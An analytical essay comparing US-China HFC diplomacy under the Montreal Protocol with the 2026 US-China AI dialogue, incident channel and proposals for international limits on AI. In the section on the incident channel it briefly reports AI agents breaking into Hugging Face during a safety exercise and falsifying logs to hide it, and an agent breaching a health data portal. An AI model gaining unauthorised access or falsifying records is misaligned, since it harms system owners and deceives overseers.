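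The change does not in itself breach the treaty. Congress implemented the treaty's limit on production and consumption through a separate part of its 2020 law, which reduces the quantity of HFCs that companies may make or import. Mondaq's *EPA Finalizes Changes To "Technology Transitions" Provisions Of The AIM Act* (2026) shows the difference between the two parts. But a supermarket system installed in 2027 will need servicing for years, and the treaty requires US HFC use in 2029 to be 70 per cent below the baseline. If demand stays high while supply shrinks, prices will rise. The EPA gave rising prices as its reason for easing the equipment rules, and it could come under pressure to ease the supply limits too.

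American companies disagree about the EPA's decision to loosen its HFC rules. Food retailers had complained about the cost and availability of substitutes. Manufacturers that had already switched objected to the delay, *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* reported in June (Chemnick, 2026). Industry groups then challenged the rule in court, and in August they asked the judges to speed up the case, arguing that the delay was hurting companies that had invested in complying (Cheuk, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*, 2026). Eighteen states, Washington, D.C. and New York City had sued in July (SEJ, *States, NYC Sue EPA For Relaxing Climate Rule Over Hydrofluorocarbons*, 2026). Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer that the administration had praised, also sued, arguing that the EPA had not loosened the rules enough (McKenna, *The Trump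 Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*, 2026).

These disputes support the domestic explanation of why the United States has stayed in the amendment. Obama's promises to Xi and Modi could not bind Trump, but companies that had built factories for the newer coolants had reason to defend the rules in court. The retailers still won a delay, which shows that industry support is limited by which companies the government listens to.

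American delegates still take part in the treaty's meetings, although Congress has stopped paying into the Fund. In July 2026 they questioned the technical panel about how much money developing countries would need and called its scenarios "maximalist", the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports. Other donors also wanted lower estimates and pointed out that the Fund had not spent all the money it received in the previous three years.

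In Kigali that November, the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported that the panel had estimated needs of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The previous package was $965 million, about half of it new. The donors promised sufficient money at Kigali, but the Fund now has little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate.

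So far this has not stopped the phase-down. UNEP reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all parties met their first targets. In developing countries the decline began in 2023, a year before most of them had to freeze production and consumption. Some of that decline may reflect the end of the baseline years in 2022, after which Group 1 countries could no longer raise their future limits by using more HFCs.

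## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

In 2013 Obama and Xi agreed to use the Montreal Protocol to help reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). The US and Chinese governments have agreed on much less about artificial intelligence. Since 2023 they have promised several times to talk about its risks, and in September 2026 they promised to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither government has published an agreement that restricts what companies may train or release. The understandings that come closest to a limit concern weapons.

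### Talks under Biden

At a meeting in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. Officials met in Geneva the following May. 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a Bulgarian newspaper report based on Chinese state radio, describes an exchange of views on technological risks and global governance. China's delegation offered to work with other countries, including the United States, on a global framework and standards for AI. It also objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, a complaint that Chinese officials and newspapers repeated in 2026.

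In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech news site Centrum.cz. The agreement sets a limit, but it probably required little of either government, since neither had announced a plan to let software make launch decisions. They also set up no way to check compliance.

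### The Beijing and Washington summits

Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Beijing summit seems to have produced little on AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication on AI risks among the results of the first two meetings, but does not specify which meeting produced it. China's commerce ministry dated the first AI dialogue to September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so in May the presidents probably agreed at most to start one. The ministry counted only talks held under the two countries' trade consultations, which excluded the 2024 Geneva meeting.

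Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the September dialogue, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It took place the weekend before Xi's state visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the wider consultations as "candid, in-depth and constructive".

The AI talks are therefore led by officials who mainly work on tariffs. Both men are senior enough to speak for their presidents, which may spare China the kind of dispute between agencies that stalled its position on HFCs before 2013. But the AI talks now depend on trade relations. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it fails, the AI talks could lapse too.

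The two governments announced the result of the Washington summit separately, whereas in 2013 both had published the same sentence. Late on 25 September the White House issued a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to its central sentence, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the two countries established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (super intelligence). They would hold the next exchange by November 2026 and open a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua, China's official news agency, reported the same three points in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

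The accounts use different names for the technology. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Xinhua and the official Chinese account of the November meeting used "AI" throughout. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human abilities, while the Trump administration applies it to AI in general. The difference would matter if the two governments ever had to decide which systems an agreement covered.

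They also disagree about where the talks might lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". In September, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. China's government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily also supported the dialogue in a November editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), but accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China.

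### The incident channel

The channel is the most practical part of the September outcome, but the two governments have left most of it undefined. Stan reports that American negotiators had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The fact sheet, however, does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Some commentators compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War.

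Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the US broadcaster VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, so that it knew about them and could warn the other. He said the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would need technical staff to handle the reports, perhaps in their existing AI safety institutions.

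Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. In one recent case, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Under Triolo's trigger, the Australian breach would not have required a call to Beijing, because the agent had entered neither an American nor a Chinese system. A two-country channel also would not notify other governments.

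Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to base the threshold on harm, and gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She thought an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

The channel is likely to work better for accidents than for deliberate attacks. A government has a reason to report an accident that began in its country, because the other side might mistake it for an attack. An attacker has no such reason, and the victim may not want to reveal how much it knows. Even a warning about an accident can expose what a company's system can do, and Triolo thought that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

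None of the experts expected the talks to lead to limits on AI soon. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested that the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He thought both were reluctant to cooperate because the United States is ahead in AI and China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thought dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit", and Sisson argued that a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later ones.

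### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), based on his prepared remarks, he wanted to protect both countries against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying the work had begun at Trump's direction.

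The exchange on testing would go beyond the September accounts, which mention only views and incidents. Each government could still let a company release a model that did badly in the tests.

Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which Chinese companies had been renting through data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the official Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that, according to the Chinese account, the two sides also promised greater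 cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough.

American officials claimed a broader agreement. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to military operations in general. The evidence for it is much weaker, however. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contains it. China's foreign ministry referred to human control of AI but did not mention specific limits on military systems.

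The two governments also have not explained what would count as human involvement. Centrum.cz points out that the American account could mean a commander approves a whole operation once or has to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supported the principle because commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. But he thought governments still lacked concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or worsen a war. Without such scenarios, it is hard to decide which steps need a human.

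The same day, Trump made the broader announcement that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. He did not say what the guardrails would restrict or when the two governments would negotiate them. The announcement was a change from his reluctance in September, but during the same trip he declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two positions are compatible if he wants a deal with China alone, with no international body to supervise it.

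The next round of the dialogue was not part of the summit, although experts had expected it around that time. UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the round as due that month. Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government had announced a result by late November.

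### APEC, the G20 and India

Other governments have had little chance to join these talks. China hosted the November meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 members include both powers. Observers had expected it to push for AI regulation, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026). On 19 November the leaders adopted a 23-point text, published with Xinhua's *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (2026). ABC Color reports that, on AI, they only praised APEC's efforts to advance discussion, such as its AI initiative. They also adopted a statement on digital technology and jobs, which People's Daily published as *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026).

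The G20 leaders were due to meet in Miami in December, with the United States as host and another Trump–Xi meeting expected. The setting resembles St Petersburg in 2013, when the G20 took up the Obama–Xi wording on HFCs. But the United States has now asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan reports. Unless that changes, other large economies are unlikely to sign a US–China understanding on AI at the Miami summit.

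India has signed several voluntary declarations on AI but agreed to no binding limits. It joined the United States and China in signing the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which recognised serious risks from the most capable systems. Modi co-chaired the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where India and China signed the closing statement and the United States did not. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, ended in another voluntary declaration. India's government has stressed access to computing power and benefits for developing countries, much as it stressed money and technology in the HFC talks. Unlike the US–India texts on HFCs, the main ones on AI are meant to expand the industry. In February 2025 Trump and Modi promised a plan to speed up the construction of AI infrastructure, and a year later India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips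 and minerals.

### The September outcome and the 2013 HFC texts

The table compares the Washington outcome with the two joint texts that Obama and Xi issued on HFCs in 2013.

| | Sunnylands, June 2013 | St Petersburg, September 2013 | Washington, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named host regime | The Montreal Protocol's expertise and institutions; the climate convention for reporting | The same | None |
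| Named object of control | Production and consumption of HFCs | The same | None; "risks and benefits", and undefined incidents |
| Direction | Down, with no figures | The same | None |
| Next procedural step | None | A contact group, with no date | Another exchange by November 2026 |
| Other states | To "work together and with other countries" | A contact group open to every party | No invitation |

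The Washington outcome is stronger than the 2013 texts only in that it sets a date for a next step. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because by June 2013 governments had been arguing over HFC proposals for four years, and the treaty they wanted to use was 26 years old. The AI dialogue was a week old when the presidents endorsed it. Some of what is missing may come later.

The lack of a host regime is probably deliberate, given what Kratsios wrote the same week. To supply one, the two presidents would have to name an institution with a wider membership, meetings that can adopt binding rules, and staff to collect reports from governments. In 2013 the US and Chinese presidents could do this by mentioning the Montreal Protocol. No AI body has similar powers over production, so governments would have to give new authority to any existing institution the presidents named.

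An agreement has to control something that officials can count or at least recognise. Customs officers can weigh a shipment of HFCs, but nobody can measure a 10 per cent cut in "risk". Governments could instead control advanced chips, the computing power used to train a model, or the release of models that fail an agreed test. The testing exchange that Bessent described is the closest the two sides have come to this. If American and Chinese officials tested for the same dangers, they could later agree to stop companies releasing models that failed. Abiri's proposal about duties before release would move the dialogue towards such a rule.

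The presidents would then have to agree what they want less of. In 2013 the two countries agreed to "phase down" HFC use and left the dates and percentages to the negotiators. On AI, both governments want their industries to grow. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he would keep pressing for more data centres, and Bessent argued that American laboratories must stay ahead. Any agreed reduction would therefore have to apply to something narrower than AI as a whole, such as one dangerous capability or use. The HFC phase-down similarly restricted one group of coolants and left companies free to sell as many air conditioners as they liked.

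Unlike the contact group, the exchange promised by November 2026 commits only the United States and China, and only to meet again. A step on AI comparable to the contact group would be setting a date to draft rules in a meeting that other countries could attend. Given China's resistance at MOP 25, even that promise would need clear instructions to the officials who carry it out.

To bring in other states, the United States and China would need to offer them a text to sign and a reason to sign it. On HFCs, the G20 paragraph served as the text, and funding from the Multilateral Fund gave states a reason to sign. Trump's phrase "the two of us" suggests that he is not looking for more signatories.

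China also lacks an obvious reward for accepting limits on AI. Its government has complained mainly about export controls, so it would most likely ask for access to American chips in return. The United States tightened those controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Trump afterwards said he wanted to sell China only "older chips". That offer may be becoming less attractive to China. Bessent says Chinese buyers are ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips they can obtain under licence, as China builds up its own chip industry.

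## Whether AI limits need a great-power deal first

The United States and China have begun a dialogue on AI without agreeing to limit it. Researchers and campaigners who want binding limits disagree about whether to start with a deal between those two governments, a coalition of smaller powers, or the United Nations. Sceptics say no route can lead to binding limits while the two powers are racing each other.

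### A deal between Washington and Beijing

The most detailed case for starting with the United States and China comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group. MIRI warns that superintelligence built with today's methods could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting its development, possibly for decades, until researchers can make it safe. The two countries would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council, which could later admit other states.

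The treaty's main limit would ban using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a new AI model. Governments would have to approve and monitor training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would rule out new models on that scale. To enforce it, officials would locate the world's AI chips. Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. The treaty would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence.

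The argument for starting with the United States and China rests on how soon others could catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone elsewhere would probably do so within a couple of years. On this view, the two countries have to act together and also bring in everyone else. To bring others in, the draft relies on the two countries' influence, access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions.

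*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to make the deal early. Suppose a government has a 20 per cent chance of winning the race and controlling everything afterwards. Its expected share is a fifth, the same as if its rival guaranteed it a fifth in advance. Most governments would prefer the guarantee, because the gamble leaves them with nothing four times out of five. But they can make this deal only while the winner is unknown, since a winner has no reason to share. The deal would also be hard to enforce, because the winner could break its promise unless the agreement had kept it from becoming that strong.

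Neither government currently wants a halt. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will did not exist, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated this when they published the proposal. *The Coalition*, by their colleagues on the MIRI Technical Governance Team, argues that rivals cooperate once a threat is grave enough, as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union did against Nazi Germany. The comparison is only partly apt, because the wartime allies faced an enemy that was already attacking and didn't have to give up their own most valuable weapons to fight it. Members of MIRI's treaty would face a danger that came largely from their own laboratories.

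### A coalition of other states

Alex Capri argues in NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* that the US and China have chosen national advantage over cooperation on safety, so building safety frameworks falls to "middle powers", including European countries, Australia, Canada and parts of Asia.

On the forum LessWrong, the user eva b summarises a plan for how such states might press the superpowers to accept limits. These states cannot win a race to superintelligence, so without a coalition they can only ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty afterwards. Under the plan, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and refuse to buy outsiders' AI services. They would agree in advance which kinds of AI research trigger which penalties, up to full economic isolation, and impose those penalties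 together. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economy and 20 per cent of its people. If one superpower later joined, the other would face everyone else alone. The plan would use the verification rules in MIRI's draft, so the two differ mainly in who should sign first.

These states have some leverage. The MIRI Technical Governance Team notes that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all AI processors, and that two of the three main suppliers of memory for those processors are Korean. Small states also started the HFC talks four years before Sunnylands.

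The HFC sponsors, however, never tried to coerce China. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett explains that such threats are hard to believe because a punishment severe enough to change a country's behaviour usually also hurts the countries imposing it, which makes them less likely to carry it out. A trade embargo on the United States or China would be ruinous for most middle powers, and Washington or Beijing could offer each of them a separate deal to leave the coalition. The coalition could more plausibly apply pressure on a specific point, such as the sale of chipmaking machines, than isolate a superpower.

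### Universal bodies

The UN General Assembly has decided to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a UN-centred system that would build on such steps. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. They and their co-authors argue that rules made by one country or region cannot constrain a technology that crosses borders, and that no country can escape its effects.

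The record on HFCs supports this approach in two ways. First, governments left out of a deal may reject it, as they did at Copenhagen. A universal body gives them a say from the start. Second, the ozone treaty's technical panel gave delegates common estimates of what each proposal would save and cost. No single government could have supplied these credibly. A UN panel could likewise give governments a common assessment of claims about dangerous capabilities.

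But neither new UN body has the Montreal Protocol's power to adopt binding controls, and the American official Michael Kratsios has ruled out letting talks drift towards global governance. He would probably regard the World Internet Conference's report as China's position, since its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and several Chinese state bodies, and it criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI processors, is also not a UN member, and its absence matters more for AI than it did for coolants.

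### The case that rivalry rules out limits for now

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chan thinks Trump was willing to approve discussions partly because he was confident the United States was ahead. If so, American interest in talking could decline as China catches up.

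The US government's reasoning supports Chan's forecast. After the Shenzhen summit, Scott Bessent said that American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. An official who believes this will see any limit on those laboratories as a loss of protection.

Some scholars also see benefits in moving faster. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned with the research organisation RAND, includes a paper by Sarah Kreps on how accelerating development could make relations between the powers more stable. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) takes the opposite view, that a race to superintelligence defeats itself. One reason to think so is that a lead large enough to guarantee one country's safety would also be large enough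 to frighten the other into sabotage or a first strike while it could still respond.

The sceptics' view fits the evidence on the situation in 2026 better than the others do, but it deserves less confidence as a forecast. Chinese experts did not expect their government to change its position on HFCs so soon, and American campaigners then expected an amendment two or three years before it came.

### What carries over from HFCs

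HFC producers could sell substitutes, and Honeywell and DuPont expected to earn more from them. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, gives a similar reason for the ozone treaty's earlier success. CFCs had cheap and effective substitutes, whereas cleaner energy was still expensive when governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol.

A limit on general AI capability would resemble the energy case. MIRI's proposal would let companies keep selling current models and developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. That would serve many customers, but it would not repay investors who had financed much larger models. A narrower limit would be closer to the HFC phase-down. If governments blocked the release of any model that helped users make weapons, a company with a safer model could take its rivals' customers, so it would have reason to support the rule.

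HFCs had little military importance to the United States or China. A country that cheated would have gained some cheap coolant, and others could have responded in time. Neither Obama nor Xi risked much if the other did nothing, so they could begin with one vague sentence at Sunnylands. On AI, a government that complied while its rival cheated might fall behind permanently. It would want to inspect the rival's data centres before stopping its own work, but those data centres may also serve the armed forces or intelligence agencies. This difference in security risk is the most important one between the two cases, and it weakens the analogy with Sunnylands in particular.

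AI chips are at least as easy to count as HFCs when they leave the factory, because so few companies can make them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that verification will probably need cooperation among several countries, since the supply chain crosses borders. Finding chips after they are sold is harder, and so is telling how their owners use them, because the same chip can train a new model or run an old one.

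A limit on computing also weakens over time. A tonne of a given HFC has the same effect on the climate whenever it escapes, so a quota set in 2024 still limits the same amount of warming in 2034. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold or restrict research into such methods, which is why MIRI's draft does both.

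Barrett explains that rich countries had a direct interest in paying poor ones to protect the ozone layer, because the damage was greater near the poles and more harmful to people with white skin, while developing countries had other priorities. The Multilateral Fund could also base its payments on known costs, such as the cost of converting a factory. Nobody can estimate what a country would give up by forgoing a more capable AI system, and no fund could compensate the United States or China for it. A fund could more realistically help other countries pay for inspectors, technical training and access to permitted systems. The UN Secretary-General has reported on ways to finance AI training and skills in poorer countries, but they rely only on voluntary contributions.

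A US–China deal on AI would have no existing regime to build on like the Montreal Protocol, which had near-universal membership and working controls. That is a reason not to expect quick results from a leaders' statement. It is also a reason not to wait for the United Nations, because its new bodies would first need powers that the United States does not want them to have.

### Aggregate-effort and weakest-link risks

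India's later schedule is the hardest part of the Kigali bargain to copy in an AI agreement. It was tolerable because each country's HFC emissions add to total warming, so if ten states use more HFCs for longer, the world loses only part of the benefit.

Barrett calls protection of the climate or the ozone layer a "summation" problem, and in his later book an "aggregate effort" problem, because the result depends on countries' combined effort. In a "weakest link" problem, the result depends on the country that does least. Eradicating a disease is the clearest example, since one country where the virus survives can reinfect the rest. Barrett also puts defence against bioterrorism in this class. A third class, "best shot", covers goods that one country can supply for everyone, such as knowledge of how to make a vaccine.

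AI risks are spread across these classes, and some do not fit any of them neatly.

| Risk | What the harm depends on | Effect of giving one state more time |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, fake images and routine cybercrime | The total across countries (aggregate effort) | The world loses a share of the benefit |
| Superintelligence that its developers cannot control | The least careful capable developer (weakest link) | Could undo the limit |
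| AI help with making a pathogen | The least guarded capable system (weakest link) | Could undo the limit |
| A dangerous model that anyone can download and copy | The least careful developer (weakest link) | Could undo the limit |
| Military AI that starts or worsens a US–China crisis | The two armed forces | Little, if the state is outside the crisis |

Cybercrime shows why the type of harm matters more than the technology. The World Internet Conference cites 11,079 incidents recorded by the EU's cybersecurity agency in the year to June 2024, 322 of which affected several member states. Most of this harm is the sum of separate attacks, so partial compliance helps. A single AI-run attack that disabled hospitals or power grids in many countries would be a weakest-link risk.

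Human control of military AI is the easiest case for a bilateral deal. Barrett finds that two countries can often enforce an agreement by themselves, because each can credibly threaten to stop complying if the other does. Research on how to make AI safe is a best-shot good, meaning that one country's discovery is enough for every country if it is shared. Neither requires giving any country a later schedule.

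### How much damage a later schedule would do

Even for a weakest-link risk, one exemption does not necessarily make a limit useless. Suppose ten states each have an independent 1 per cent chance of building a catastrophic system in any year. The chance that at least one does so is about 9.6 per cent a year. If nine stop completely and the tenth gets more time, the risk falls to 1 per cent a year.

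But companies and researchers barred from dangerous projects at home could move to the tenth state and bring the risk back towards its original level. The MIRI Technical Governance Team gives this particular weight because few people have the necessary skills. HFC producers could have moved too, but chemical plants are slow to build, and the ozone treaty restricts trade with non-parties. The Kigali negotiators could also make up for a slow start with deeper cuts later, but nobody could undo the release of an uncontrollable AI system.

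The danger of exempting a state grows with time. Kigali gave India's group four more years than other developing countries before its freeze. If training methods improved threefold each year, the operations needed to train a given model would fall 81-fold over four years. A model that took 10²⁴ operations at the start would then take about 1.2 × 10²², just above the monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft. If the exempt state's researchers published their methods, developers everywhere could use them, whereas India's HFC production did not make other countries' HFCs more potent.

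This calculation probably exaggerates the threat from a single country. The threefold rate comes from a worldwide industry with vast computing resources, and most of that industry would be under the limit. The MIRI Technical Governance Team itself expects that a state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. A state allowed to import chips freely during its extra years would be much more dangerous than one allowed only to keep using the chips it already had.

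Barrett doubts that treaties suit weakest-link problems, which require every country to act, because governments can decline to join. The eradication of smallpox, coordinated by the World Health Organization, shows that universal action is possible. Eradication cost about $100 million more than ordinary control of the disease and saved about $1.35 billion a year, yet it nearly failed because governments contributed so little.

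The last country to eliminate smallpox gained enormously, because it could then stop vaccinating. The last country developing advanced AI might instead gain by continuing after its rivals had stopped. It would share their interest in stopping only if its leaders believed that advanced AI would destroy them too. Much of the disagreement between MIRI and the sceptics is about whether governments will come to believe this before someone builds it.

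### Who could hold India's place

India obtained its schedule because its demand was rising, it had started late and the parties would not act without its consent. It could be in a similar position on AI. Its government wants more access to computing power, and the country has nearly a fifth of the world's population, which would make it an attractive early member of a middle-power coalition. But India depends on imported chips, so for now it could more easily withhold political consent than build a frontier system against its suppliers' wishes.

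The Gulf monarchies, which shared India's schedule at Kigali, have the energy and capital to host large data centres, and companies could move there. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea can also block a deal, because chip controls would fail without them, but they are established suppliers with no obvious claim to extra time.

China could also make the argument about AI that India made about HFCs. India complained that developed countries and China had already built their industries. China is behind the United States in AI, and a freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead, so Chinese negotiators might ask for time to catch up. Washington would be very unlikely to agree, since the extra time would remove the advantage it is trying to protect. A deal between the two would therefore have to bind both from the same date and compensate China in some other way.

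The best alternative to delay is supervised access. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests that late joiners could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, with technical assistance and help with costs. The founding members would also pay for much of the early monitoring. A country could then expand its use of AI in medicine or farming without gaining an unmonitored ability to train dangerous models. MIRI's draft would also allow other influential states to sit on the executive council, which would give a large late entrant a say in later changes to the thresholds.

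Negotiators could still stagger some obligations. Poorer countries could adopt rules on labelling fake images later, for example, because the harm from these images accumulates and the amount added by a delay would be tolerable. They could also have more time to set up reporting systems for small computing facilities. But the ban on the most dangerous training would have to start everywhere at once, or at least before any exempt state had the chips to break it.

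The serious drawback of supervised access is that the supplier can cut it off. On 20 November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ. Four days earlier his administration had restricted the computing power that Chinese firms could rent overseas. Before Kigali, an Indian official insisted that the donors' commitment be absolute. India would probably want computing facilities on its own territory, under joint supervision, with a guarantee that would survive a change of government in Washington.

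### What would settle the disagreement

Some future events would favour one position over the others.

| Position | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A US–China deal must come first | The two adopt a limit with inspections, and states that had resisted one then join | Other states put a binding limit into effect, and the two powers join later |
| A coalition can draw the two in | Suppliers of chips or chipmaking machines attach safety conditions to exports, and Washington or Beijing changes its rules in response | Members abandon the conditions under pressure from either power |
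| Universal bodies should lead | Both powers use the UN panel's findings to set a common threshold | The panel reports a serious danger and neither power acts |
| Rivalry rules out limits for now | A serious AI accident leads both to speed up or break off talks | Each lets the other's inspectors into its data centres |

A single effective limit on advanced AI, adopted without a great-power deal, would disprove the claim that such a deal must come first. The claim is harder to prove, because even if a treaty followed a US–China deal, the deal might only have sped up a treaty that was already likely, as the 2013 Sunnylands agreement on HFCs may have done with the Kigali Amendment.

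A joint US-Chinese statement alone would prove little, as China's conduct at MOP 25 showed. A better test would be whether officials from the two countries agreed on what inspectors could see and count at their first technical meeting after their leaders made a promise. On later schedules, the most useful evidence would be whether a large late entrant accepted the common start date in exchange for supervised computing. If India or a Gulf state refused a well-funded version of that offer and still demanded more time, the Kigali method of giving some countries later schedules would be unsafe for risks that a single unrestrained country could create for everyone.
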